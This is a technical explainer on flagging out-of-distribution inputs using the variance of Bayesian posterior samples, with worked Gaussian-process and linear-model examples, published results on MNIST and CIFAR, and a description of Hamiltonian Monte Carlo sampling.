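# Using posterior sample variance to flag out-of-distribution inputs, and scoring the detector with ROC AUC

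## What the detector does and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a trained model has received an input unlike its training data. One approach keeps many versions of the model and measures how much their outputs vary. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits can only answer with a digit from 0 to 9, even when it is shown a picture of a shoe. Suppose there are ten versions of this classifier, with different internal settings but about equally good at reading digits. All ten return 7 for a clear 7, but for the shoe, four return 7, three return 2, two return 5 and one returns 1. Training pushed the versions to agree on digits but not on shoes, so the spread in their answers suggests that the picture may be unlike the training data.

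If the ten versions come from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model's possible settings, the size of that spread is the posterior sample variance. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested a case like the shoe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, drew 500 versions of it, and compared several ways of flagging pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing and shoes.

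### What counts as out-of-distribution

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a much larger population of possible inputs. The distribution, written $p(x)$, describes how probable each input $x$ is. An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. For the digit classifier, an ID input is another handwritten digit from similar writers, scanned in the same way.

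Out-of-distribution (OOD) is harder to define. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that no universal mathematical definition exists. They work with inputs that are unlikely under $p(x)$ or lie outside its support, the region where $p(x)$ is above zero, without claiming that this is the right definition. This report follows their usage but also counts an input as OOD if it comes from another distribution, such as a different dataset, which matches how researchers run their tests. Some cases are still awkward. Images of digits fill a thin slice of the space of all pixel patterns, and a little noise can move a perfectly readable 7 outside it, but it is not obvious that anyone would want the detector to flag that image.

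Much of the field defines out-of-distribution (OOD) more narrowly. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether an input's true label lies outside the set of training labels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the definition of "distribution" vary by application, but adds that most researchers take OOD to mean new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift, and calls a change that leaves the label intact, such as a move from handwritten to typewritten characters, covariate shift. If a detector trained on handwritten digits flags a typewritten 7, it is correct if OOD means "from another distribution" but has raised a false alarm if OOD means "has no correct label". Researchers also separate near OOD inputs, which resemble the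 training data, from far OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it; for a digit classifier, a letter is nearer than a shoe.

Training a model in several stages, each on different data, raises a further difficulty because an input can be unlikely under one stage's data and ordinary under another's. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes stating which stage's data the input is unlikely under. A digit classifier trained once on one dataset avoids this problem, which is one reason it makes a good teaching case.

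### From one network to many plausible ones

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the labels in the training data. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many others would have fitted the same data about as well. Bayesian inference accounts for the others by giving each setting a probability.

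It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over settings chosen before looking at the data. A common kind of prior favours weights close to zero. Next comes the likelihood, which measures how well a setting accounts for the training labels. To compute it for a classifier, one takes the probability that the network with those weights gives to the correct label of each training image, and multiplies these together. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over settings after the data have had their say:

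$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $w$ is a setting of the weights, $D$ is the training data, $p(w)$ is the prior and $p(D \mid w)$ is the likelihood. The denominator $p(D)$ only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

A toy network has three possible settings, A, B and C, which are equally probable under the prior. The training labels have a likelihood of 0.04 under A and B and 0.02 under C, so the posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A posterior sample is one setting drawn with these probabilities, and each sample is a complete, usable model. A and B fit the training digits equally well but may make quite different predictions for an image of a shoe. Real networks have far too many possible settings to compute $p(D)$ exactly, so in practice the samples are nearly always approximate.

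The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that uncertainty is low when the sampled models agree and high when they disagree. D'Angelo and Henning state the extra assumption needed for OOD detection, which is that the settings with high posterior probability agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. Training helps greatly with the agreement, because a setting that misclassifies clear digits gets a low likelihood and so a low posterior probability, but Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee the disagreement.

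### What the samples put out

For each class, a classifier first computes a number called a logit, which can take any value and is larger for classes that fit the input better. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the largest logit from 2 to 4 increases its class's probability to 0.94. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to softmax's use of the fast-growing exponential function, since small increases in a logit can change the probabilities substantially. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, the predicted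 digit received a probability of 91% on average.

A softmax probability of 0.94 does not necessarily mean a 94% chance of being right, especially when the input is not a digit. Posterior sample variance adds a comparison across models sampled from the posterior. It is the variance of their outputs for a single input, where the outputs can be logits or softmax probabilities.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

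A classifier can be unsure for different reasons, and only some of them suggest an OOD input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however well one knows the right model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the toss of a fair coin, which studying the coin further does not help predict. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a person who knows no Swahili and may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

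In the digit classifier, a badly blurred digit that might be a 3 or an 8 produces aleatoric uncertainty. If ten posterior samples each give 0.5 to "3" and 0.5 to "8", the variance is zero because their predictions are identical. For an unknown symbol, five samples might give 0.98 to "3" and 0.02 to "8", while the other five give the reverse. The average is again 0.5 for each digit, but every sample is now 0.48 away from the average, so the variance is 0.48 squared, or about 0.23. The averaged probabilities alone cannot distinguish the blurred digit from the unknown symbol, which is the main reason for looking at the spread.

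Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST by adding ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones, and used clothing images as the OOD inputs. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. A single network's entropy was high on ambiguous digits, but for the same OOD image it could be low, high or anything between, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data produced it. Entropy from one network is therefore a poor guide to unfamiliarity, but a measure of disagreement captures the variation between networks.

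More training data may not remove epistemic uncertainty about OOD inputs, even though epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part that "more data" removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. There are two kinds of input, but the training data contain only one. A hidden coin toss decides the label of the other kind and has no effect on the training labels. No amount of training data reveals the toss, but a single labelled example of the missing kind does. Similarly, a million more digits need not settle how a digit classifier should respond to a shoe. D'Angelo and Henning also observe that disagreement outside the support of $p(x)$ may survive unlimited training data, and they wonder whether "epistemic" is still the right word for it. This persistence helps detection, since a signal that faded everywhere as the training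 set grew would be of little use.

Researchers also measure epistemic uncertainty in different ways. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) finds the term applied to variances, information measures and estimates of data density. In practice, the separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is imperfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes tests in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs about as well as estimators of epistemic uncertainty. The blurred digit and the unknown symbol each show mainly one kind of uncertainty, but real inputs often mix the two.

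### The procedure in four steps

Building a working detector from these parts takes four steps.

1. Draw the posterior samples. Raina and Schmah used 500. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five separately trained networks as a default, and many researchers use such networks as stand-ins for posterior samples.
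2. Compute a score. Run the input through every sample and reduce the outputs to one number, arranged so that a higher number means the input is more likely to be OOD. The variance is one such number.
3. Test the score on ID inputs kept out of training and on inputs known to be OOD, usually from another dataset. The ROC curve and the area under it (AUC) summarise how well the score separates the two groups.
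4. Set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Raina and Schmah describe choosing it from held-out ID inputs. A threshold that 5% of held-out digits exceed will flag about one genuine digit in twenty.

The known OOD inputs enter only at the third step. The samples come from training on digits alone, and one can set the threshold without any images of shoes. This is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a deployed classifier might receive. However, a good test result on shoes is much weaker evidence that the detector works on other inputs, such as letters or X-rays. The detector also needs a lot of computation, since 500 samples mean 500 runs of the network for every input.

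### Where the method came from

Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but deep-learning work on the problem is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016 and with showing how to evaluate detectors by reusing existing datasets as OOD inputs. Their detector needs only one network and treats an input as suspect when its largest softmax probability, often called the softmax confidence, is low.

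Softmax confidence works fairly well as a detector despite the 91% confidence on random noise, because genuine digits tend to receive even higher confidence and a detector needs only a difference between the groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input looks more suspect than a randomly chosen ID one, so guessing gives 50%. For the digit classifier, it was 90% against the noise, 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets, and 85% against printed letters, which received a mean confidence of 92%. Li and colleagues, who are severe critics of OOD detection in general, still describe softmax confidence as highly competitive on newer benchmarks. Any method that needs many samples has to improve on this baseline by enough to justify the extra computation.

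Lakshminarayanan and colleagues posted their work on deep ensembles in December 2016 and presented it at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. They trained each network on the full dataset from a different random start, and proposed the ensemble as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Using the variance of several networks' predictions to estimate uncertainty was already a common rule of thumb. On a toy problem of fitting a curve to 20 noisy points, they found that this worked worse than training the networks to estimate both the curve and the noise.

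For classifiers, they defined disagreement as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average. They used it mainly to pick out examples for inspection, and their main comparison of digits with letters relied on the entropy of the averaged prediction instead. The early evidence for disagreement as an OOD signal therefore came partly from inspecting images by eye. The networks disagreed more on the letters that looked least like digits, and agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An "I" is OOD because it comes from a set of letters, but its image may be quite probable under the distribution of handwritten digits.

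## Why an ideal posterior should vary more away from the training data, and when it does not

The detector needs posterior samples whose predictions agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Training produces the agreement, but the disagreement has to come from the prior. A training set of digits contains no shoes, so it gives no direct reason to prefer one sample's prediction for a shoe over another's. Broadly, the predictions for a shoe disagree if they already disagreed under the prior and training on digits did not happen to remove that disagreement.

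An ideal model would therefore start with the same high variance for every input, and training would reduce it only near the training data. Some models come close to this, but many common neural networks do not.

### A model that behaves as hoped

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A posterior sample is then a whole function instead of a setting of weights. The user chooses an average function, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. The prior variance at $x$ is $k(x, x)$. A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

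$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly it falls.

Suppose there is one training input, $x_1$, with a label $y$ equal to $f(x_1)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. To find out how much $y$ reveals about the function at a new input $x_*$, one can predict $f(x_*)$ by a multiple of the label, $a y$. The expected squared error of this prediction is

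$$k(x_*, x_*) - 2a\,k(x_*, x_1) + a^2\left(k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2\right).$$

The error is smallest when $a = k(x_*, x_1) / (k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2)$. For jointly Gaussian quantities, the error that remains is independent of $y$, so its variance is the posterior variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*) \mid y] = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2}.$$

This is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the training point. The label does not appear in this expression, so the variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels.

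With a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and the training point at 0, the formula becomes $1 - e^{-x_*^2}/1.01$. The variance is about 0.01 at 0, 0.64 at 1 and 1.00 at 3. At three length scales, the training point has almost no effect and the variance is back at its prior level. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) describes the same return to the prior for Gaussian processes in general, and notes that the prior often has a high variance. The return to the prior helps detection only if the prior variance is high.

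With $n$ training inputs, the single covariance becomes a list $k_*$ of covariances between $x_*$ and each training input, and the denominator becomes a matrix $K$ of covariances among the training inputs, with the noise variance added along its diagonal:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*) \mid y] = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the term subtracted from the prior variance as a weighted sum, $\sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$, and point out that it resembles a kernel density estimate. Kernel density estimation is a standard way to estimate $p(x)$ by placing a small bump on every training input and adding the bumps up, so the estimate is high where inputs are crowded together. The RBF kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, so the posterior variance is, loosely, a constant minus an estimate of $p(x)$. For this model, high variance therefore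 means that the input is unlikely under the training distribution.

The resemblance is only rough. The weights $\beta_i$ can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With training points at 0 and 1 and a new input at −1, the weight on the point at 1 is about −0.35. The variance also depends mostly on whether there are training data nearby, and much less on how many. If there are a hundred training points at 0 instead of one, a density estimate based on raw counts grows a hundredfold, while the variance at an input of 1 only falls from 0.636 to 0.632.

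### A linear model with one unused feature

A linear model with two features predicts $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Suppose both weights have a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1. In each of the 100 training points, $x_1$ is either 1 or -1 and $x_2$ is 0.

The posterior variances follow from adding up precisions, where precision means one divided by the variance. Each weight starts with a precision of 1, and each training point adds the square of the matching feature divided by the noise variance. The first weight ends with a precision of $1 + 100 = 101$ and a variance of $1/101$. The second gains nothing, because its feature was always 0, and keeps its prior variance of 1. The variance of the output is then

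$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{x_1^2}{101} + x_2^2.$$

The posterior variance is 0.0099 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 4.01 at (1, 2), where the second feature takes a value it never had in training. A detector based on the variance would easily flag the second input.

At (0, 0) the variance is exactly zero because every setting of the weights predicts 0 there, even though no training point had a first feature of 0. Adding a constant term to the model, also with a prior variance of 1, does not solve the problem. If the training points are split evenly between plus and minus 1, the variance at (0, 0) becomes 0.0099, half the new variance at (1, 0), so the unseen input still has a lower variance than the training inputs. The variance also rises slowly as the first feature grows. Without the constant term, it is only 0.99 at (10, 0), far outside the training range.

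The detector is therefore very sensitive to some departures from the training data and almost insensitive to others, depending on the model. It can also detect a broken relationship between features. If the two features were always equal in training, either both 1 or both −1, the variance would be about 0.01 at (1, 1) but 2 at (1, −1), even though each feature's value appears in the training data.

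### Unused pixels in neural networks

The handwritten digits in MNIST also have unused features, because many pixels near the edge of the image are black in every training picture. These pixels have the value zero, so the weights attached to them don't affect the training predictions. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove that if such a weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. They extend the result to any fixed linear relationship among the inputs, so if the training images never vary in some direction, the first-layer weights in that direction keep their prior distribution.

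To check this, they sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. Along directions in which the digits hardly varied, the sampled weights almost exactly followed the prior. Ordinary training instead searches for the single most probable setting of the weights, so a prior centred on zero drives the unused weights towards zero.

The leftover randomness is harmless until one of those pixels is nonzero. Each sampled network then multiplies the pixel by a different random weight and passes the result to later layers. On digits with added Gaussian noise, the averaged prediction of the sampled networks (the Bayesian average) was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. On clean digits, the figures were 98.2% and 98.5%. A bigger network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour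 photographs in ten classes. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44% for the Bayesian average and 69% for the single network.

Random weights on a newly lit pixel hurt accuracy but could help detection, since they should make the samples disagree. Although Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy and not detection, their treatment of linear models supports this idea. In a linear model, moving an input out of the region occupied by the training data leaves the average prediction unchanged and raises the variance across samples, as in the example above. A network's average prediction suffers as well because networks are not linear.

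Which image changes increase the variance depends on the type of network. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so no weights are specific to edge pixels. Shifting a digit sideways produces mostly the same patches, while noise creates patches unlike any in the training set. Predictions from a convolutional posterior's samples might therefore vary widely for a noisy 7 but hardly at all for a shifted one.

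To improve accuracy on altered images, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that shrinks the weights in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It should also weaken the detector, because it reduces output variance away from the training data. In the linear example, cutting the second weight's prior variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers the output variance at (1, 2) from 4.01 to 0.05. The prior is therefore useful for classifying the noisy 7 but probably not for flagging it.

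### Exact inference is not enough

D'Angelo and Henning argue that a detector can perform poorly even with exact sampling, because predictions drawn from the exact posterior need not differ on OOD inputs. Approximate sampling introduces additional errors.

Their simplest example has only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range. Suppose $h$ is always one unit above $g$ and the noise variance is 0.25. Each training point then typically multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by about 7.4. After five points, the odds are around 22,000 to 1, and the variance across posterior samples is about 0.00005 at every input, including those a million units from the training data. The Bayesian calculation is correct, but the variance does not show how far an input is from the training data.

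A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but whether this makes the method work depends on which functions are probable under the prior. To study this without sampling errors, D'Angelo and Henning use a result that Radford Neal proved in the 1990s. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed activation function to it. If a network has one layer of these units and its weights have suitable independent priors, its output becomes a Gaussian process as the number of units grows without limit. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. The activation function determines the kernel, so the posterior variance has the exact formula given above.

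The most common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel lacks both of the properties that made the RBF kernel work. To begin with, the prior variance is not constant. For one hidden layer, two input features and weight and bias variances of 1, the kernel formula reduces to

$$k(x, x) = 1.5 + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{4},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the distance of the input from the origin. The prior variance is 1.5 at the origin and 26.5 at a distance of 10. Before any training, then, the model already has different variances for different inputs, and the posterior variance mixes this pattern with the effect of the data.

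The ReLU kernel also depends on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, and does not measure how far apart they are. The effect is clearest in a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants normally added to each weighted sum. Multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten, whatever the weights are, so training data that fix the output at $x$ also fix it at $10x$, however far away that is. Bias terms weaken this link but do not make the kernel a measure of distance.

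*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the work, illustrates this consequence with 50 training points drawn from two concentric rings, leaving no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. With the RBF kernel, the variance was high in both empty regions. With ReLU networks it was not, and a detector would have missed inputs in the centre.

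Real networks have a finite number of units, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They trained on 20 points from two clusters in the plane, using layers of 5 or 100 units, and kept 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the map of the variance resembled the one for the infinitely wide network. They found a similar problem when they treated the task as classification, where samples of a small ReLU network agreed with each other in parts of the plane that had no training data. These are visual comparisons on two-dimensional toy problems, but they suggest that poor sampling is not the only cause.

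The prior on the weights matters as well as the activation function. In another test, the researchers fitted a curve with the same network under two priors. One prior divided the variance of each weight by the width of the layer, and the other did not. Both fitted the training data well, but their variances away from the data were vastly different. This is because a network's output adds up contributions from all its hidden units, so without the division its prior variance grows with the number of units. A good fit to the training data is therefore little help in predicting which prior will produce a useful detector.

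### What happens with images

D'Angelo and Henning also tested the exact variance on images. They divided MNIST into five pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a separate model on each pair, with 1,000 training images. To keep exact inference possible, they treated the task as regression, with a target of −1 for one digit and +1 for the other. They used images of the remaining digits as near OOD inputs and images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as far OOD inputs.

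For an infinitely wide ReLU network, the ID test digit with the highest variance had much higher variance than the clothing image with the lowest. A search of flat two-dimensional slices through image space for the points of lowest variance found pictures that barely looked like digits. The paper recommends this kind of search as a general check on which images a detector scores as most familiar.

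These were extreme cases, however, and the averages are much kinder to the method:

| Kernel | Test accuracy (%) | AUC, other digits | AUC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network | 98.86 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error-function network (S-shaped activation) | 98.76 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
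| Cosine network, weight variance 1 | 98.88 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 10 | 99.48 | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 100 | 98.99 | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU network's AUC of 0.995 on clothing is close to perfect, although theory gives no good reason to expect its kernel to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The RBF kernel, which has the strongest theoretical support, does slightly worse on clothing and about the same on other digits. With a length scale of 1, the RBF kernel is clearly the worst in the table.

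A proposed explanation is that the RBF kernel compares two images pixel by pixel, across 784 pixels, which is a poor guide to whether they show the same sort of thing. If the length scale is short, 1,000 training images cannot cover all the ways of writing a digit, so ordinary test digits get high variance. If it is long, some OOD images fall inside the region of low variance. No length scale avoids both errors, because some OOD images are closer to the training images in pixel distance than some test digits are.

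The theory and the image results disagree somewhat. Variance can detect OOD images well even without a clean link to $p(x)$ in two dimensions, and such a link does not guarantee good detection on images. The theoretical case against ReLU networks is best read as a warning that good results on one set of OOD images may not carry over to another.

### Does good generalisation work against detection?

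D'Angelo and Henning claim that generalising well may itself make a model worse at detecting OOD inputs. Their example is a sine curve with 35 noisy training points between 0 and 12.5, about two full periods. They fitted it once with an RBF kernel and once with a periodic kernel, which forces the function to repeat.

The periodic kernel predicted held-out points better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, though the spread across runs was large. It also kept the variance low far outside the training range. The earlier example with one training point at 0 shows why. If the function must repeat every 3 units, an observation at 0 is just as informative about the value at 3, so the variance there is 0.01 instead of 1.00. The periodic model extends the curve correctly along the whole line, but its variance gives almost no sign that an input is outside the training range.

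A theoretical bound on a model's error supports the claim. The bound is tighter when the model fits the training data well and when the posterior stays close to the prior. A narrow prior, concentrated on functions like the true one, helps keep the posterior close to it, whereas high variance on OOD inputs needs a broad prior.

This argument has a limit. For a Gaussian process, the distance between posterior and prior in the bound depends only on the function's values at the training inputs. A prior that was periodic between 0 and 12.5 and broad everywhere else would get the same bound and still have high variance outside that range. But choosing such a prior requires knowing in advance where the familiar region ends, and D'Angelo and Henning note that people often build in prior knowledge without considering the support of $p(x)$. The conflict comes from assumptions about how a function continues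 beyond the data, and a model can be accurate on ID inputs without making such assumptions.

Their image results do not show a clear trade-off either. The three kernels with the highest AUC on clothing have the lowest test accuracy. But the cosine network with a weight variance of 100 is less accurate than all the RBF kernels and has a lower AUC on clothing than two of them. On other digits there is no obvious pattern. The accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, about as much as they vary between pairs of digits.

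The claim does hold where prior knowledge applies beyond the training data, as with the sine curve or the prior that Izmailov and colleagues designed for noisy images. It is debatable whether low variance is a fault in these cases. If the curve really is periodic, the distant predictions are correct and there may be no reason to flag those inputs. But the variance still won't show whether an input is new, which relates to Li and colleagues' broader objection that uncertainty about the label is the wrong thing to measure.

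### Networks designed to have high variance

If the variance depends on the prior, one remedy is to choose a network with a more suitable prior. Henning and colleagues tried an RBF network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre. With 500 units, it had high variance in the middle of the two rings and in the gap between them, where the ReLU networks had failed. But the prior on the centres is concentrated around the origin, so few units respond strongly to a distant input and the variance falls far from the origin. Spreading the centres more widely moves this drop further out.

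In *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) designed activation functions that imitate the Matérn kernels, a widely used family that includes the RBF kernel as its smoothest member. They trained image classifiers on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on all ten. The score was the standard deviation across repeated runs of one network with some units randomly switched off, a substitute for posterior samples that takes less compute. With a ReLU in the last hidden layer, the scores of known and unknown classes did not separate at all. With the Matérn activations, the scores separated, and the less smooth activations separated them more. Both versions were 97% accurate on the classes they had been trained on, so changing one layer improved detection without reducing accuracy. The researchers proved the link to Matérn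 kernels only for a single, infinitely wide hidden layer.

These activations have the same weakness as the RBF network. Far enough from the training data, the variance drops to zero, as Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) show in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*. Their remedy is to use a sine wave as the activation function. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\sqrt{2}\sin(wx + b)$, and the bias $b$ is equally likely to take any value between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Averaging the product of the unit's outputs at two inputs over all values of $b$ gives

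$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[2\sin(wx + b)\sin(wx' + b)\right] = \cos\left(w(x - x')\right).$$

The result depends only on the difference between the inputs, so the prior has the same properties at every location. When the inputs coincide, the result is $\cos 0 = 1$, so the prior variance is 1 everywhere. Averaging over the weight $w$ as well, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, gives $\exp(-(x - x')^2/2)$, the RBF kernel from the worked example. Although the activation is periodic, the network's functions need not be, because different units have different frequencies. Far from the data, the posterior variance returns to 1 and stays there.

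Meronen and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, and from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. All the models, including the ReLU one, had higher variance on OOD images than on ID ones. But the ReLU model had higher variance on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, even though SVHN looks much less like its training data. Sine activations made the networks harder to train and their posteriors harder to approximate, and the researchers needed relatively many hidden units to compensate.

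In these experiments, only the last hidden layer had the special activation, so the kernel compares features computed by the earlier layers rather than the images themselves. If those layers map an unfamiliar image to features like those of the training images, the last layer cannot recover the difference, even with the special activation.

A recent comparison suggests that high variance away from the data is still far from automatic. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) mapped the variance of eight methods on a toy problem with three clusters of points. It singles out three whose variance grows with distance from the training data, in both the logits and the probabilities. Two of them approximate a trained network by a linear model. The third, the Spectral Normalized Gaussian Process, requires changes to the network and its training.

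### Setting the prior on functions directly

Another approach keeps the network unchanged and states the prior in terms of its outputs. It is hard to say what values a million weights should have, but one can reasonably ask for smooth functions with a variance of 1 everywhere.

*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) does this with extra inputs called context points, which need no labels. During training, a penalty applies to outputs at these points that would be improbable under a chosen Gaussian process. The method then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, again using the Gaussian process as the prior. On toy problems, the variance rose outside the training data, while a standard version of the same approximation stayed confident there.

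On images, the result depended heavily on the context points. The researchers trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST and measured how often a single threshold on its uncertainty correctly classified images as ID or OOD. Accuracy was 99.4% when the context points were images of handwritten Japanese characters. It was 79.7% when they were random noise, no better than the standard approximation's 80.1%. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the network realistic images from outside the training set. The uncertainty in this test also included aleatoric uncertainty, not just disagreement between posterior samples, since the researchers' plots use predictive entropy.

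D'Angelo and Henning had already pointed out that methods of this type enforce the chosen prior only on a region that the user specifies, which they regard as close in spirit to training on OOD data. They illustrate this with a network of 3,000 hidden units whose weight prior was constructed to match a Gaussian process over a limited range. The network's functions looked right only inside that range. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) likewise warns that a network matched to a Gaussian process on some inputs may be overconfident or too uncertain elsewhere. It proposes learning a periodic activation function along with the prior to try to extend the match further.

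Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, still describe imposing such priors on networks as challenging, although they find that a single wide hidden layer can match a desired prior well if its activation function is flexible enough. Even with a close match, the user must choose the prior and the inputs on which to enforce it, and for images both choices require some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

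## Drawing the posterior samples

The network and prior determine the posterior, but a detector also needs samples from it. Approximate sampling can change how much the samples' predictions vary on unfamiliar inputs, so a detector may fail even where the exact posterior would have worked.

Many of these distortions arise because a network's posterior has many peaks, called modes, where the probability is higher than at nearby weight settings. Suppose there are two equally probable modes. For an image of a shoe, samples near the first give the digit 7 a probability of about 0.9, samples near the second give it about 0.1, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.02. The variance across all samples is $0.4^2 + 0.02^2$, or about 0.16. Sampling around only one mode gives a variance of 0.0004, about 400 times smaller.

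### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings are lower. Drawing each sample takes three steps.

1. Give the particle a random push by drawing a momentum $m$ from a standard Gaussian, with one component for each weight.
2. Simulate its motion in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one adjusts the momentum using the slope of the log posterior, moves the weights along the momentum, and adjusts the momentum again.
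3. Accept the final setting $w'$, which has momentum $m'$, with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\log p(w' \mid D) - \log p(w \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m'\rVert^2\right)\right\}.$$
Otherwise, count the old setting $w$ again.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the expression in the exponent would be zero and every proposal would be accepted. The third step corrects for the errors introduced by simulating in finite steps. If the chain runs for long enough, its samples follow the exact posterior. The first samples still depend on the starting point, so users discard the samples from this initial period, called burn-in.

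The method takes a lot of computation because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. They set the length of each simulated path to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. For a spherical Gaussian, a path of this length makes the next sample independent of the last. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, or about an hour.

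The researchers ran three chains, discarded 50 samples from each and kept 240 per chain, 720 in total. At an hour per sample, each chain needs about 12 days. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes over the data in ordinary training. They offered it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and called it impractical for most real uses.

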